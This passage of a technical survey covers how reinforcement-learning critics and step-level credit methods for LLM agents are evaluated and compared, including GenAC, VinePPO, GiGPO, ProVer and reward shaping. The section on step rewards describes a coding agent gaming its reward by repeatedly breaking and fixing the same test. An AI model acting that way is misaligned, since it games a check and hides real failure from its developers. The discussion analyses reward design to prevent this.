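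A check can also miss errors if its sample leaves out unfinished episodes. Many developers drop episodes that hit the length limit, because the reward for unfinished work is misleading. Suppose an agent hits the limit in 40% of episodes, scoring 0, and succeeds in half of the rest, scoring 1. Its value at the start is 0.3, but a critic trained only on finished episodes learns 0.5, and an EV computed on finished episodes cannot reveal the error. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with unfinished episodes dropped. The reward among finished episodes rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Dropping unfinished episodes only from the policy's training, and keeping them in the critic's, gave higher reward and fewer unfinished episodes.

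### Ranking and calibration

A ranking check compares the critic's predictions partway through two attempts at the same task, one that later succeeded and one that failed, to see whether the successful attempt had the higher prediction. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so predictions of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 for the four episodes above also get 1, although their EV is only 0.06.

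An AUC computed across different prompts has the same limitation as EV. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a critic for agents that can search or run Python. Given only the question, the critic predicted whether the 7-billion-parameter model could answer unaided or needed a tool, with an AUC of 0.93. This prediction is useful for deciding whether to call a tool, but not for judging whether a particular search went well.

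A harder test asks the critic to pick the best of several continuations from the same point. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, sampled up to eight next segments for each of 1,024 mathematics problems and measured each segment's value with 32 further runs. An ordinary critic picked the best of two segments 60% of the time and the best of eight 20% of the time, where chance would give 50% and 12.5%. Even a perfect critic would score below 100%, because 32 runs leave a standard error of up to 0.09 in each measured value.

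A critic is calibrated if its predictions match the agent's success rates. When it predicts about 0.7, for example, the agent should succeed about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error groups predictions into ranges and averages the gap between prediction and success rate across them. Computing it requires only finished episodes, but each range needs many, since even 100 episodes in a range leave a standard error of about 0.05 in its success rate.

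Kumar and colleagues measured a critic's calibration error with two kinds of value pretraining and with none. The error was 0.043 when the pretraining data mixed questions the model could and could not answer unaided, each attempted with and without tools. It was 0.137 when the data was chosen randomly. Without pretraining, the error was 0.238, and the predictions hardly varied with the true success rate. The agent trained without value pretraining also scored about nine points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take two searches. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a critic that always predicts the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but has an explained variance (EV) of 0.

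### Continuations from saved points

The most direct check is to save a point in an episode, let the policy continue from it many times, and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction. This Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of up to 0.125 with 16 continuations and about 0.03 with 256. Li and colleagues used 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points in 64 responses. They found that training the critic at a few spaced points instead of at every token lowered its error within responses by 36%, 11% and 21% at three stages of the response.

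Checking a critic's estimates by sampling continuations takes a lot of compute for agents. Checking a single prediction with 128 continuations from the middle of a 131,000-token software repair would take about 8 million tokens. The developer also has to restore the files and running programs exactly as they were, because restoring the text alone would not reproduce the agent's situation.

A critic's average error over many problems can hide large errors on some of them. *Trust the Critic More* uses the critic in place of the final reward only on problems that pass a readiness test. A problem passes if the critic's recent average error is below one threshold, its latest error on that problem is below a stricter threshold, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. The method still runs full continuations on a quarter of the problems that pass, to detect errors that appear later.

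When the researchers removed the per-problem condition and used the critic on every problem once its average error was low, the model's score on olympiad proofs fell from 13.6% to 13.1% between steps 30 and 40. A comparable run that kept the condition reached 15.3% at step 40, when only 18% of the sampled problems had met the condition.

### GenAC and critics that reason in text

In an April 2026 study, Shan and colleagues used Monte Carlo estimates to test whether larger critics are more accurate. They froze one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate and amount of training for each size and repeated every set-up with ten random seeds. They tested the critics at 14,190 points in partial solutions, sampling 16 continuations from each. The error was similar at every size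 but varied sharply between seeds.

Their explanation comes from complexity theory. An ordinary critic is a transformer that produces its estimate in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a transformer can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that take a fixed number of parallel steps however long the input is. Earlier work constructed decision problems whose values are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can represent those values exactly, and making it wider doesn't help. Reasoning in text adds sequential steps, and with polynomially many of them a transformer can compute everything in P.

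The intuition is plausible, since it is hard to know how a long calculation will end without doing some of it. But the theorem shows only that hard cases exist, and partial mathematics solutions may not be among them. It also concerns exact values under the best possible policy, whereas a critic needs approximate values under the current one. Other results suggest that part of the problem lies in training. Li and colleagues used spaced points to make an ordinary critic more accurate without having it reason in text.

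In GenAC, a method proposed by Shan and colleagues, the critic reasons in text and then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. It scores the policy's response after each segment of about 120 tokens. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward 1 − (R − V)², where R is the actual return and V is the critic's estimate. Ordinary critics minimise the same squared error. Shan and colleagues also tell the critic the policy's size and recent average reward, and ask it to infer the policy's ability from the partial solution.

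The mean squared errors below show how much each part contributes:

| Critic | With information about the policy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, and the untrained Qwen model did worse than that. GPT-5 did better but was still inaccurate, because judging the mathematics in a partial solution is a different task from predicting what an 8-billion-parameter model will do next. Two facts about the policy helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from training on the policy's actual results. Models newer than GPT-5 may guess better, but they would lack the same information.

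Critics that reasoned had lower errors than ordinary ones at every size, and their errors fell as size increased. They also ranked segments better, picking the best of two 71% of the time and the best of eight 33% of the time.

The effect on the trained policy was much smaller. After 200 training steps, GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks in a single run. VC-PPO, which uses an ordinary pretrained critic, averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs. GenAC beat VC-PPO's three-run average by more than three points on two competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but was slightly behind on the other four benchmarks combined. This is weak evidence that a more accurate critic trains a better policy.

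Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. The difference in running time could be larger, because the critic writes about 300 tokens for every 120 from the policy and generating text is slow. They calculate that scoring ten points per response instead of 33 would reduce the computation to 2.4 times GRPO's, but they did not test how this would affect learning. The critic might add proportionally less computation for agents. One 300-token judgment per turn would add about 19,000 tokens to a 64-turn software repair of 131,000 tokens, if 300 tokens are enough to judge a half-finished repair.

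### Disagreement between small critics

*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) presents AsyPPO, which averages the predictions of two small critics. When two copies of the same pretrained model were trained on the same episodes, they behaved almost identically, so averaging their predictions achieved little. AsyPPO instead trains each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt.

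The critics' disagreement shows how much a prediction depends on which episodes a critic saw. Liu and colleagues' method, AsyPPO, uses this disagreement in two ways. First, it drops the 20% of tokens with the smallest disagreement from the policy's update, because it assumes there is little left to learn from them. This raised the average score by about six points when each episode was used for four updates. Second, it excludes the 20% of tokens with the largest disagreement from the entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. These tokens are often irrelevant to the reasoning, typically adverbs and interjections, and excluding them added about seven points.

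The two critics can agree and both be wrong, because they start from the same weights and can share the same flat predictions. The main evidence for these two rules is better training results, not a comparison with measured values. As a check on accuracy, disagreement is most useful for finding points to test with Monte Carlo rollouts.

With a 14-billion-parameter policy, AsyPPO beat GRPO by about three points and used about 20% less peak memory than PPO with a full-size critic. A single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could not guide this policy, but two of them could, and so could a single 4-billion-parameter critic. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the best score rose steadily as the two critics got larger. This seems to conflict with GenAC's finding on size, but Liu and colleagues measured the policy's score during training, while Shan and colleagues measured prediction error on a frozen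 policy. A larger critic may adapt faster to a changing policy even if it ends up no more accurate.

### Critics on new tasks

A critic that worked on new tasks would save value pretraining. Shan and colleagues tested critics trained on one set of mathematics problems, DeepScaleR, on three other sets:

| Test set | Ordinary critic, squared error | GenAC's critic, squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
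| DeepScaleR | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA, science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

GenAC's advantage was larger on every new set. The errors are not comparable between sets because they depend on how much the true values vary. Qwen3-8B-Base solves only about 7% of AIME 2024 problems, so even a critic that always predicted 0 would have a small error on that set. The ordinary critic's error doubled on MATH500, possibly because it had learned to predict the lower success rate of its training problems.

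*V0* uses a general value model that takes examples of what a policy can and cannot do as input, so the model needs no retraining as the policy changes. The model predicts success only from the starting prompt, so it estimates how difficult the prompt is for a given policy but does not help evaluate individual steps.

There is less evidence for agents with tools. *T1* describes a critic pretrained on one collection of terminal tasks and then used on another, but the comparison run without pretraining used different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of pretraining. Kumar and colleagues found their largest gains on MuSiQue, a question set they had kept out of training. The critic isn't used after training, so these gains show that the policy's skills carried over.

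### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| EV below zero early in training | The critic has had too little training | Pretrain it, or use the group average until EV is positive (Pan and colleagues) |
| High EV across prompts, near zero within each prompt | The critic has learned only which tasks are easy | Judge it within groups; show it a reference solution, which raised EV in every environment tested (Venkatraman and colleagues) |
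| Flat predictions where Monte Carlo values change sharply | Every token has the same target | Train the critic at a few spaced points (Li and colleagues) |
| Predictions bunched together and poorly calibrated | Missing or unbalanced pretraining data | Mix tasks the agent can and cannot do (Kumar and colleagues) |
| Predictions outside the range of possible rewards | An unbounded output | Bound the output (Qi and colleagues) |
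| Low average error, but learning stalls | Large errors on some problems | Test each problem separately (*Trust the Critic More*) |
| More and more episodes hit the length limit | The critic never trains on unfinished episodes | Keep them in the critic's training (Zhou and colleagues) |
| A few prompts dominate the critic's updates | Their rewards vary more than those of other prompts | Divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards (Zhou and colleagues) |
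| Larger batches no longer improve the policy update | Bias from the critic's predictions | Raise λ (Wei and colleagues) |
| EV stays high while the reward collapses | Probably a fault outside the critic | Check the policy's update rule; changing PPO's clip stopped one such collapse (Qi and colleagues) |

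## Estimating the value of a step without a trained critic

The continuations used to test a critic can also estimate the value of a step directly, without training a second model. Restarting the agent from every step takes a lot of computation, so several methods restart from fewer points. Others avoid restarts and rely on situations that happen to repeat, or on a language model's judgment of each step.

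### Restarting from every step

*VinePPO* estimates the value of steps in mathematical solutions without a trained critic. The policy writes a solution, which the training code splits into reasoning steps. At each boundary between steps, the code samples K continuations of the partial solution from the policy (nine by default) and averages their rewards. The change in this average across a step is the advantage of every token in the step. The rest is ordinary PPO, and the policy update does not use the continuations as training data.

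The estimates have no systematic error, but they are noisy. For rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true value and K is the number of continuations. With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, that is about 0.17. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.24 when both values are near 0.5. The coding agent's wrong edit has an advantage of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, so it would still usually be detectable. Nine continuations are too few to reliably detect a step that changes the chance of success by 0.05. Reducing the advantage's standard error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations at each point.

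In *VinePPO*'s main accuracy test, an estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the average of 256 continuations. PPO's value network improved to 65% accuracy during training, while estimates from nine continuations stayed between 70% and 90%. With nine continuations, the possible estimates closest to 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss it by more than 0.05. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from points where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

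The value network performed close to chance when picking among five next steps, yet its explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, probably because it had learned which problems were easy. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The paper suggests this is because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. The continuation estimates became more accurate towards the end, because the result was less uncertain.

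Sampling so many continuations made each training iteration up to five times slower than PPO's for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. *VinePPO* still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. Increasing K from 1 to 3 to 9 raised accuracy and reduced the time needed to reach it. These experiments date from 2024, before the better ways of training critics described earlier, so PPO would be a stronger baseline today.

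*VinePPO* also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. This matters when good problems are scarce, because the model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. A plausible explanation for the higher test accuracy is that more precise credit reinforces fewer incidental features of a successful solution, though the experiments do not test this directly.

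Valuing each step by sampling continuations from it would take a great deal of compute for a long agent task. Nine continuations from each turn of a 64-turn software repair would generate about 38 million tokens, equivalent to about 290 complete episodes, to assign credit in a single episode. Much of that compute would be wasted if agents resemble the mathematics models in *VinePPO*, where most steps barely changed the chance of success.

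### Restoring an environment

Restarting from an intermediate step is easy in mathematics because the text so far is the whole state. For a coding agent, feeding the earlier text back to the model does not restore a deleted file or a stopped program.

Zhang shows that text alone can be insufficient to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the agent always succeeds. It may be that the first action would have succeeded whatever the coin showed, while the second would have succeeded only when the coin chose it. The reverse may also be true. Both cases produce the same records, but the better action differs. Restoring the full state and trying both actions would show which is better.

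Agents usually run in isolated environments called containers, which are not designed to be copied while running. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains that copying a running Docker container means stopping it, saving its files and restarting it, which loses everything in memory. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, avoids this problem by forbidding background processes. Everything that lasts from one turn to the next is then on disk, so copying the filesystem after each turn is enough. However, this rules out tasks in which the agent has to keep a server running.

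Other systems copy the memory too. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves files and memory while the agent waits for the language model's next response, so this adds little delay. *BunshinRL* (2026) lets copies of a desktop environment share most of their memory, which reduces the amount each copy needs from about 1 gigabyte to 0.5. Neither approach can undo changes outside the container, such as an email the agent has sent. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, warns that its restored copies may behave differently when external services are involved.

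### Branching episodes into trees

Tree-shaped sampling uses restarts to produce training episodes as well as value estimates. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) start with a few complete episodes, pick turns in them at random, and run the policy onward from those turns. A branch from a random turn requires generating about half an episode on average, so two trees with three extra branches each provide eight episodes for about five episodes' worth of generation.

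Tree-GRPO compares each episode with the others in its tree and with those in all the trees, then adds the two resulting advantages. The advantages within a tree sum to zero, so they roughly cancel for the turns that all its episodes share. This leaves a comparison between the turns after each branching point. On questions that require searching, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one trained with four times the budget on separate episodes. Searching doesn't change the environment, so feeding the earlier text back to the model was enough to restart an episode from a branching point.

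Some methods branch where the policy is uncertain instead of at random points. According to *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), TreeRL branches where uncertainty about the next token is highest. This avoids using runs on tokens that were almost certain, but uncertainty can also be high over wording that doesn't affect the result.

### Choosing one segment to test

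In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (September 2026) use a language model to identify where restarts are worthwhile. Their method, ProVer, begins with an ordinary GRPO group of eight episodes. If some but fewer than half succeed, a judge model reads one of the successes, searches the failures for recurring difficulties, and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have determined the outcome.

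ProVer then restores the environment just before and just after the segment the judge proposed, and runs the current policy eight times from each point. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment. Otherwise, the proposal has no effect.

Jung and colleagues trained two small models on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a set of questions that require searching. The table gives average scores over the three tasks.

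| Method | Where the extra runs start | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No extra runs | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with ProVer's budget | The beginning | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| SPO-tree | A fixed branching pattern | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| SPO-chain | Fixed segment boundaries | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| ProVer with random segments | A random segment | not tested | 59.7% |
| ProVer | The judge's segment | 59.4% | 64.4% |

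ProVer outperforms GRPO by 5.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger, which are relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%. Extra episodes did not help GRPO, and neither did testing random segments, so most of the benefit seems to come from the judge's choice of segments. On SearchQA, 19.5% of random segments raised the measured success rate, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments that judges proposed.

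The extra text was modest, at 2% to 17% more generated tokens than GRPO. Token counts don't include the time spent restoring environments. On ALFWorld, SPO-tree generated about a third fewer tokens than GRPO but took more than twice as long per update. ProVer took 10% longer than GRPO on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA.

The results vary with the judge in a way that is hard to explain. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, 62.4% with the stronger GPT-5.4 and 62.8% with a local 9-billion-parameter model. Jung and colleagues conclude that a strong judge is unnecessary, and they may be right, but their error bars come from repeated evaluations, so differences of two points may just be variation between training runs.

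Keeping only positive differences also introduces a bias. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the policy succeeds half the time from both its start and its end. With eight runs from each point, the runs from the end do better about 40% of the time by chance, and the average bonus is about 0.1. Because ProVer never subtracts credit, it could reward the repair in a successful coding episode, but the wrong edit would keep the positive score that GRPO gave it.

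### Comparing actions in repeated states

Episodes that start from the same point often pass through the same states later. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeats to compare actions without restarts. The method, GiGPO, finds every visit to an identical state within a group of eight episodes and collects the actions the agent took there. It scores each action by the reward that followed, discounted by the number of steps until the reward arrived, and subtracts the average score for that state. It then adds the result to the episode's GRPO advantage.

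Suppose a shopping agent visits the same page of search results three times across two episodes. In the first, it opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In the second, it clicks through to the next page and fails. With γ = 0.9, opening the wrong item has a return of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, opening the right item 0.9 and clicking to the next page 0. Subtracting the average of 0.54 gives advantages of +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. The actions are ranked correctly, but only the discount makes opening the right item score higher than opening the wrong one, which still gets positive credit because the agent recovered.

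| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, no division by the standard deviation | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

These gains over GRPO are large and take almost no extra computation, since the comparisons add about half a second to a six-minute iteration. But they do not show that GiGPO is better than a good critic. The SAPO paper reports exactly the same GRPO scores, which suggests a shared set-up. Its PPO with turn-level advantages did better than GiGPO in three of four cases. When Jung and colleagues trained newer models, GiGPO's average was 1.5 points above GRPO's for the smaller model and slightly below it for the larger one.

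GiGPO depends on how often states repeat. Throughout training in ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because an untrained agent goes in circles. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight visits because all eight episodes followed much the same route. By then the agent usually takes the same action each time, so there are fewer different actions to compare.

Repeats are rarer in more complicated environments. In AppWorld, where agents work through the programming interfaces of simulated apps, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of only two visits per state, and a comparison between two episodes is extremely noisy. Repeats may be even rarer in software repair, because two attempts that have edited the same file slightly differently are no longer in the same state. If no state repeats, GiGPO becomes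 GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, but then the method could compare actions taken in different circumstances.

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that even visits to exactly the same state may have different histories. A shopping agent that has already rejected the first item has more information than one seeing the page for the first time, so its chance of success is different. Ignoring these differences can seriously bias the advantages. The paper's method, HGPO, also forms smaller groups of visits that share more of their history. This reduces the bias but leaves fewer episodes in each comparison.

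### Using hindsight

Hindsight methods look back from a successful result and ask how much more likely an action was, given that success. The ratio they need is

ρ = P(action | state, success) / P(action | state)

By Bayes' rule, ρ equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For the coding agent's wrong edit, ρ is 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29, and for the repair it is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

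The numerator is the hard part of the ratio to estimate. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by putting the successful outcome into the policy's prompt and measuring the probability the policy then assigns to each action. This takes one pass over existing text and about 8.3% of training time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method, HCAPO, reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, well above GRPO and about level with GiGPO.

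However, HCAPO's measure is only loosely related to ρ, because it divides by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the episode rather than by the action's ordinary probability. An action the agent would take anyway, such as running the tests at the end, can therefore score highly even though its true ratio is 1. In successful episodes, HCAPO also ignores negative hindsight scores, so it wouldn't penalise the wrong edit.

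### Judges and process advantage verifiers

A language model can also score each step directly. Jung and colleagues tested one such method, CriticSearch, in which a model that sees the whole episode labels every action as good or bad. With the same judge model as ProVer, CriticSearch averaged 54.3% for the smaller policy and 62.3% for the larger, compared with ProVer's 59.4% and 64.4%. CriticSearch needs no restarts, which is an advantage when the environment can't be restored. Zhang considers scores from judges and process reward models (which rate single steps) to be only stand-ins for credit until someone has checked them against actual continuations.

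*Rewarding Progress* describes process advantage verifiers, which are trained before reinforcement learning. Developers have a separate prover policy continue from many partial solutions, then train a model to predict how much each step changes the prover's chance of success. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives this prediction as a bonus for the step. Unlike a critic, the verifier can stay fixed while the policy changes, because the prover does not change.

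The prover must be separate from the policy because the policy gradient already weights each step by its advantage under the policy, so rewarding that advantage would add nothing. One kind of prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If a step raises the chance of success in one attempt from 0.1 to 0.2, it raises the chance with four attempts from 0.34 to 0.59, which is a clearer signal. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 0.97 to almost 1.

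On mathematics problems, models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were more than seven percentage points more accurate after training with these bonuses than after training with an outcome reward alone. They also needed only about a sixth of the training to match the accuracy reached with the outcome reward. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models. These are 2024 results on short solutions, and collecting the continuations would take far more computation for agents.

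### When a step reward changes the goal

A bonus for intermediate steps can change which behaviour earns the most reward. If a coding agent gets a point whenever a failing test starts to pass, and loses nothing when a test breaks, it scores highest by repeatedly breaking and fixing the same test. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses paid at every step can also favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which episodes score best.

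Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the discounted change in potential for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

because the potentials in between cancel. If the final potential is always 0, the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that episodes of limited length need this condition on the final state. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states can change the best policy, unless the developer knows more about the task.

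If the coding agent's potentials are the values 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8, with 0 at the end and γ = 1, the bonuses are +0.2, −0.5, +0.6 and −0.8. Adding the final reward of 1 makes the last one +0.2, so the step rewards equal an accurate critic's TD errors. The guarantee holds even if the potentials are inaccurate. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model score each state from 0 to 1 and uses the scores as potentials, so bad scores cannot change the best policy.

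Potential-based shaping bonuses can still slow learning down if the potential is bad. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of action values, these bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the table's initial values, so a good potential speeds learning up.

The effect of the bonuses also depends on how the training method adds them up. With γ = 1, the total reward from any state s onward becomes R − Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline, and a good potential reduces noise. GRPO gets no benefit if it adds the bonuses to each episode's total, because every total in the group falls by the same amount, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average.

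The bonuses in *Rewarding Progress* look like potential-based shaping, since each is a change in the prover's value. If training added them up over the rest of the solution, they would only rescale the outcome reward and add a baseline. Instead, each step receives only its own bonus, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply. With a bonus weight of 1, a step that lowers the policy's chance of success by 0.1 but raises the prover's by 0.2 would still get positive credit. The paper therefore requires that steps' effects on the prover's chance of success not differ too much from their effects on the policy's.

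## How much an agent learns from each episode

A method that estimates the value of each step should need less experience to reach a given score. Researchers call this sample efficiency, but they may measure experience in episodes, distinct tasks, generated tokens, compute or hours. These measures can give very different results.

Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, had an agent attempt each of 749 software tasks several times with its earlier attempts in its prompt. With the record of those attempts still in its prompt, the same model then wrote a new action for each recorded point, and was trained to take those actions without the record. This step, which they call Experience Distillation, needed no further episodes and no critic. The trained model solved 51.4% of the tasks, against 17.7% for PPO, which used 9.6 times as many episodes. But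 the model also wrote about 2.8 tokens of new text for every token of collected experience. Counting both, PPO would have used only about 2.5 times as many tokens if its episodes were about as long.

Some methods from earlier sections also do well on one measure and badly on another:

| Comparison | Better on | Worse on |
|---|---|---|
| Experience Distillation and PPO | Episodes: 9.6 times fewer | Extra text: 2.8 tokens per token of experience |
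| SAO and GRPO | Score from the same number of episodes | Distinct tasks: 128 per update instead of 16 |
| SPO-tree and GRPO, on ALFWorld | Tokens: about a third fewer | Time per update: more than twice as long |
| GenAC and GRPO | Score after 200 updates: 51.9% instead of 50.0% | Computation per update: 3.8 times as much |

Which measure matters depends on what is scarce. In a simulated environment, an episode requires little beyond tokens and computing time. If each episode requires a laboratory test or a lawyer's review, to use two examples from Gou and colleagues, it can be worth using much more computation to avoid running another one.

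### The information in a pass-or-fail score

If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result of one episode carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, and 0.08 bits at 1%, where failure is almost certain and so reveals very little. At 1%, it takes about 12 episodes to provide one bit. With software repairs of 131,000 tokens each, that is about 1.6 million tokens.

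In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining, while reinforcement learning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning and perhaps less than 1 bit per million on the longest agent tasks. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning therefore builds deep but narrow skills, and that developers will see fewer unexpected abilities outside the tasks they train on.

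The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), gives the example of an entrepreneur who finds out after ten years whether her business has succeeded. By then she has learned a great deal, very little of it from that result. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, replies that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw". He objects that one number sets the credit for a whole attempt, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would review the attempt and decide which parts had gone well.

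Ord describes a limit on how much information a score can carry, while Karpathy's complaint is mostly about how training uses the score. A critic can help with the latter, but a pass-or-fail score still carries at most one bit.

### Do few bits mean slow learning?

Ord describes his figures as upper limits. A model may learn less than the limit, some bits are more useful than others, and a score for partial success could carry more than one bit.

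The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) raises the stronger objection that language models learn quickly from reinforcement learning. They often improve noticeably within ten updates, and can go from barely managing a task to doing it nearly perfectly within a few hundred to a few thousand updates. The essay attributes this to the fact that every bit in the score is about success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text are about wording unrelated to the task.

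The essay's evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation uses every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model's own text contains little that is new to it apart from which attempts passed, and imitation throws away the failures. Ten updates are also more experience than they sound, since at 128 episodes each they could provide up to 1,280 bits.

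A simple calculation gives a better reason why few bits can be enough. Suppose an agent solves a task once in 100 attempts, and training makes it always behave as it does in those successes. The KL divergence of the new behavior from the old, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, however long the episodes are. The agent already knows how to write code, and only has to do more often what it sometimes does now. For a task it solves once in a million attempts, the change would still be only about 20 bits, but the agent would need about a million attempts to see one success. At low success rates, the difficulty is finding successes. This fits Patel's argument, which the essay accepts, that pretraining has to bring a model to a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can do much.

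The ceiling also applies only to the score. An episode contains error messages, test logs and file contents, and Gou and colleagues found that an agent can learn a lot from them. Their model solved 5.3% of the software tasks before training and 8.0% after imitating the collected episodes directly. Experience Distillation reached 51.4% from the same episodes. Much of that gain was specific to the tasks the agent had practised, since its success rate on 494 other tasks rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The scores contained the same number of bits for both methods, so that number cannot explain the difference in their results.

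### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known recent case for value functions in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As developers usually train language models, an agent learns nothing from an attempt until it has finished and received a score.
2. People often know sooner. A chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can sense how badly it is going without a teacher.
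3. A value function would give an agent the same sense. If an approach looked unpromising after a thousand steps, the agent could learn at that point not to choose it again.
4. An agent with a value function therefore doesn't have to wait for the end, and should learn more from the same computation.

The description of current practice is right for group baselines. The driving example is less clear, because a teenager has more than a value function to draw on. Sutskever says he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, and that evolution may have given people much of what they need for vision and movement. Ten hours of practice might be enough mainly because the learner already knows so much. Sutskever also mentions a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. He takes this as a hint that emotions are part of the human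 value function, but the case concerns decision-making rather than how fast people learn.

The third step depends on whether a critic can be accurate enough. Patel raised the objection from *DeepSeek-R1* that a partial attempt is a poor guide to the result. Sutskever replied that predicting the result might be difficult, but "nothing deep learning can't do". Experiments with GenAC and with spaced training points partly support his view, because both methods made critics more accurate.

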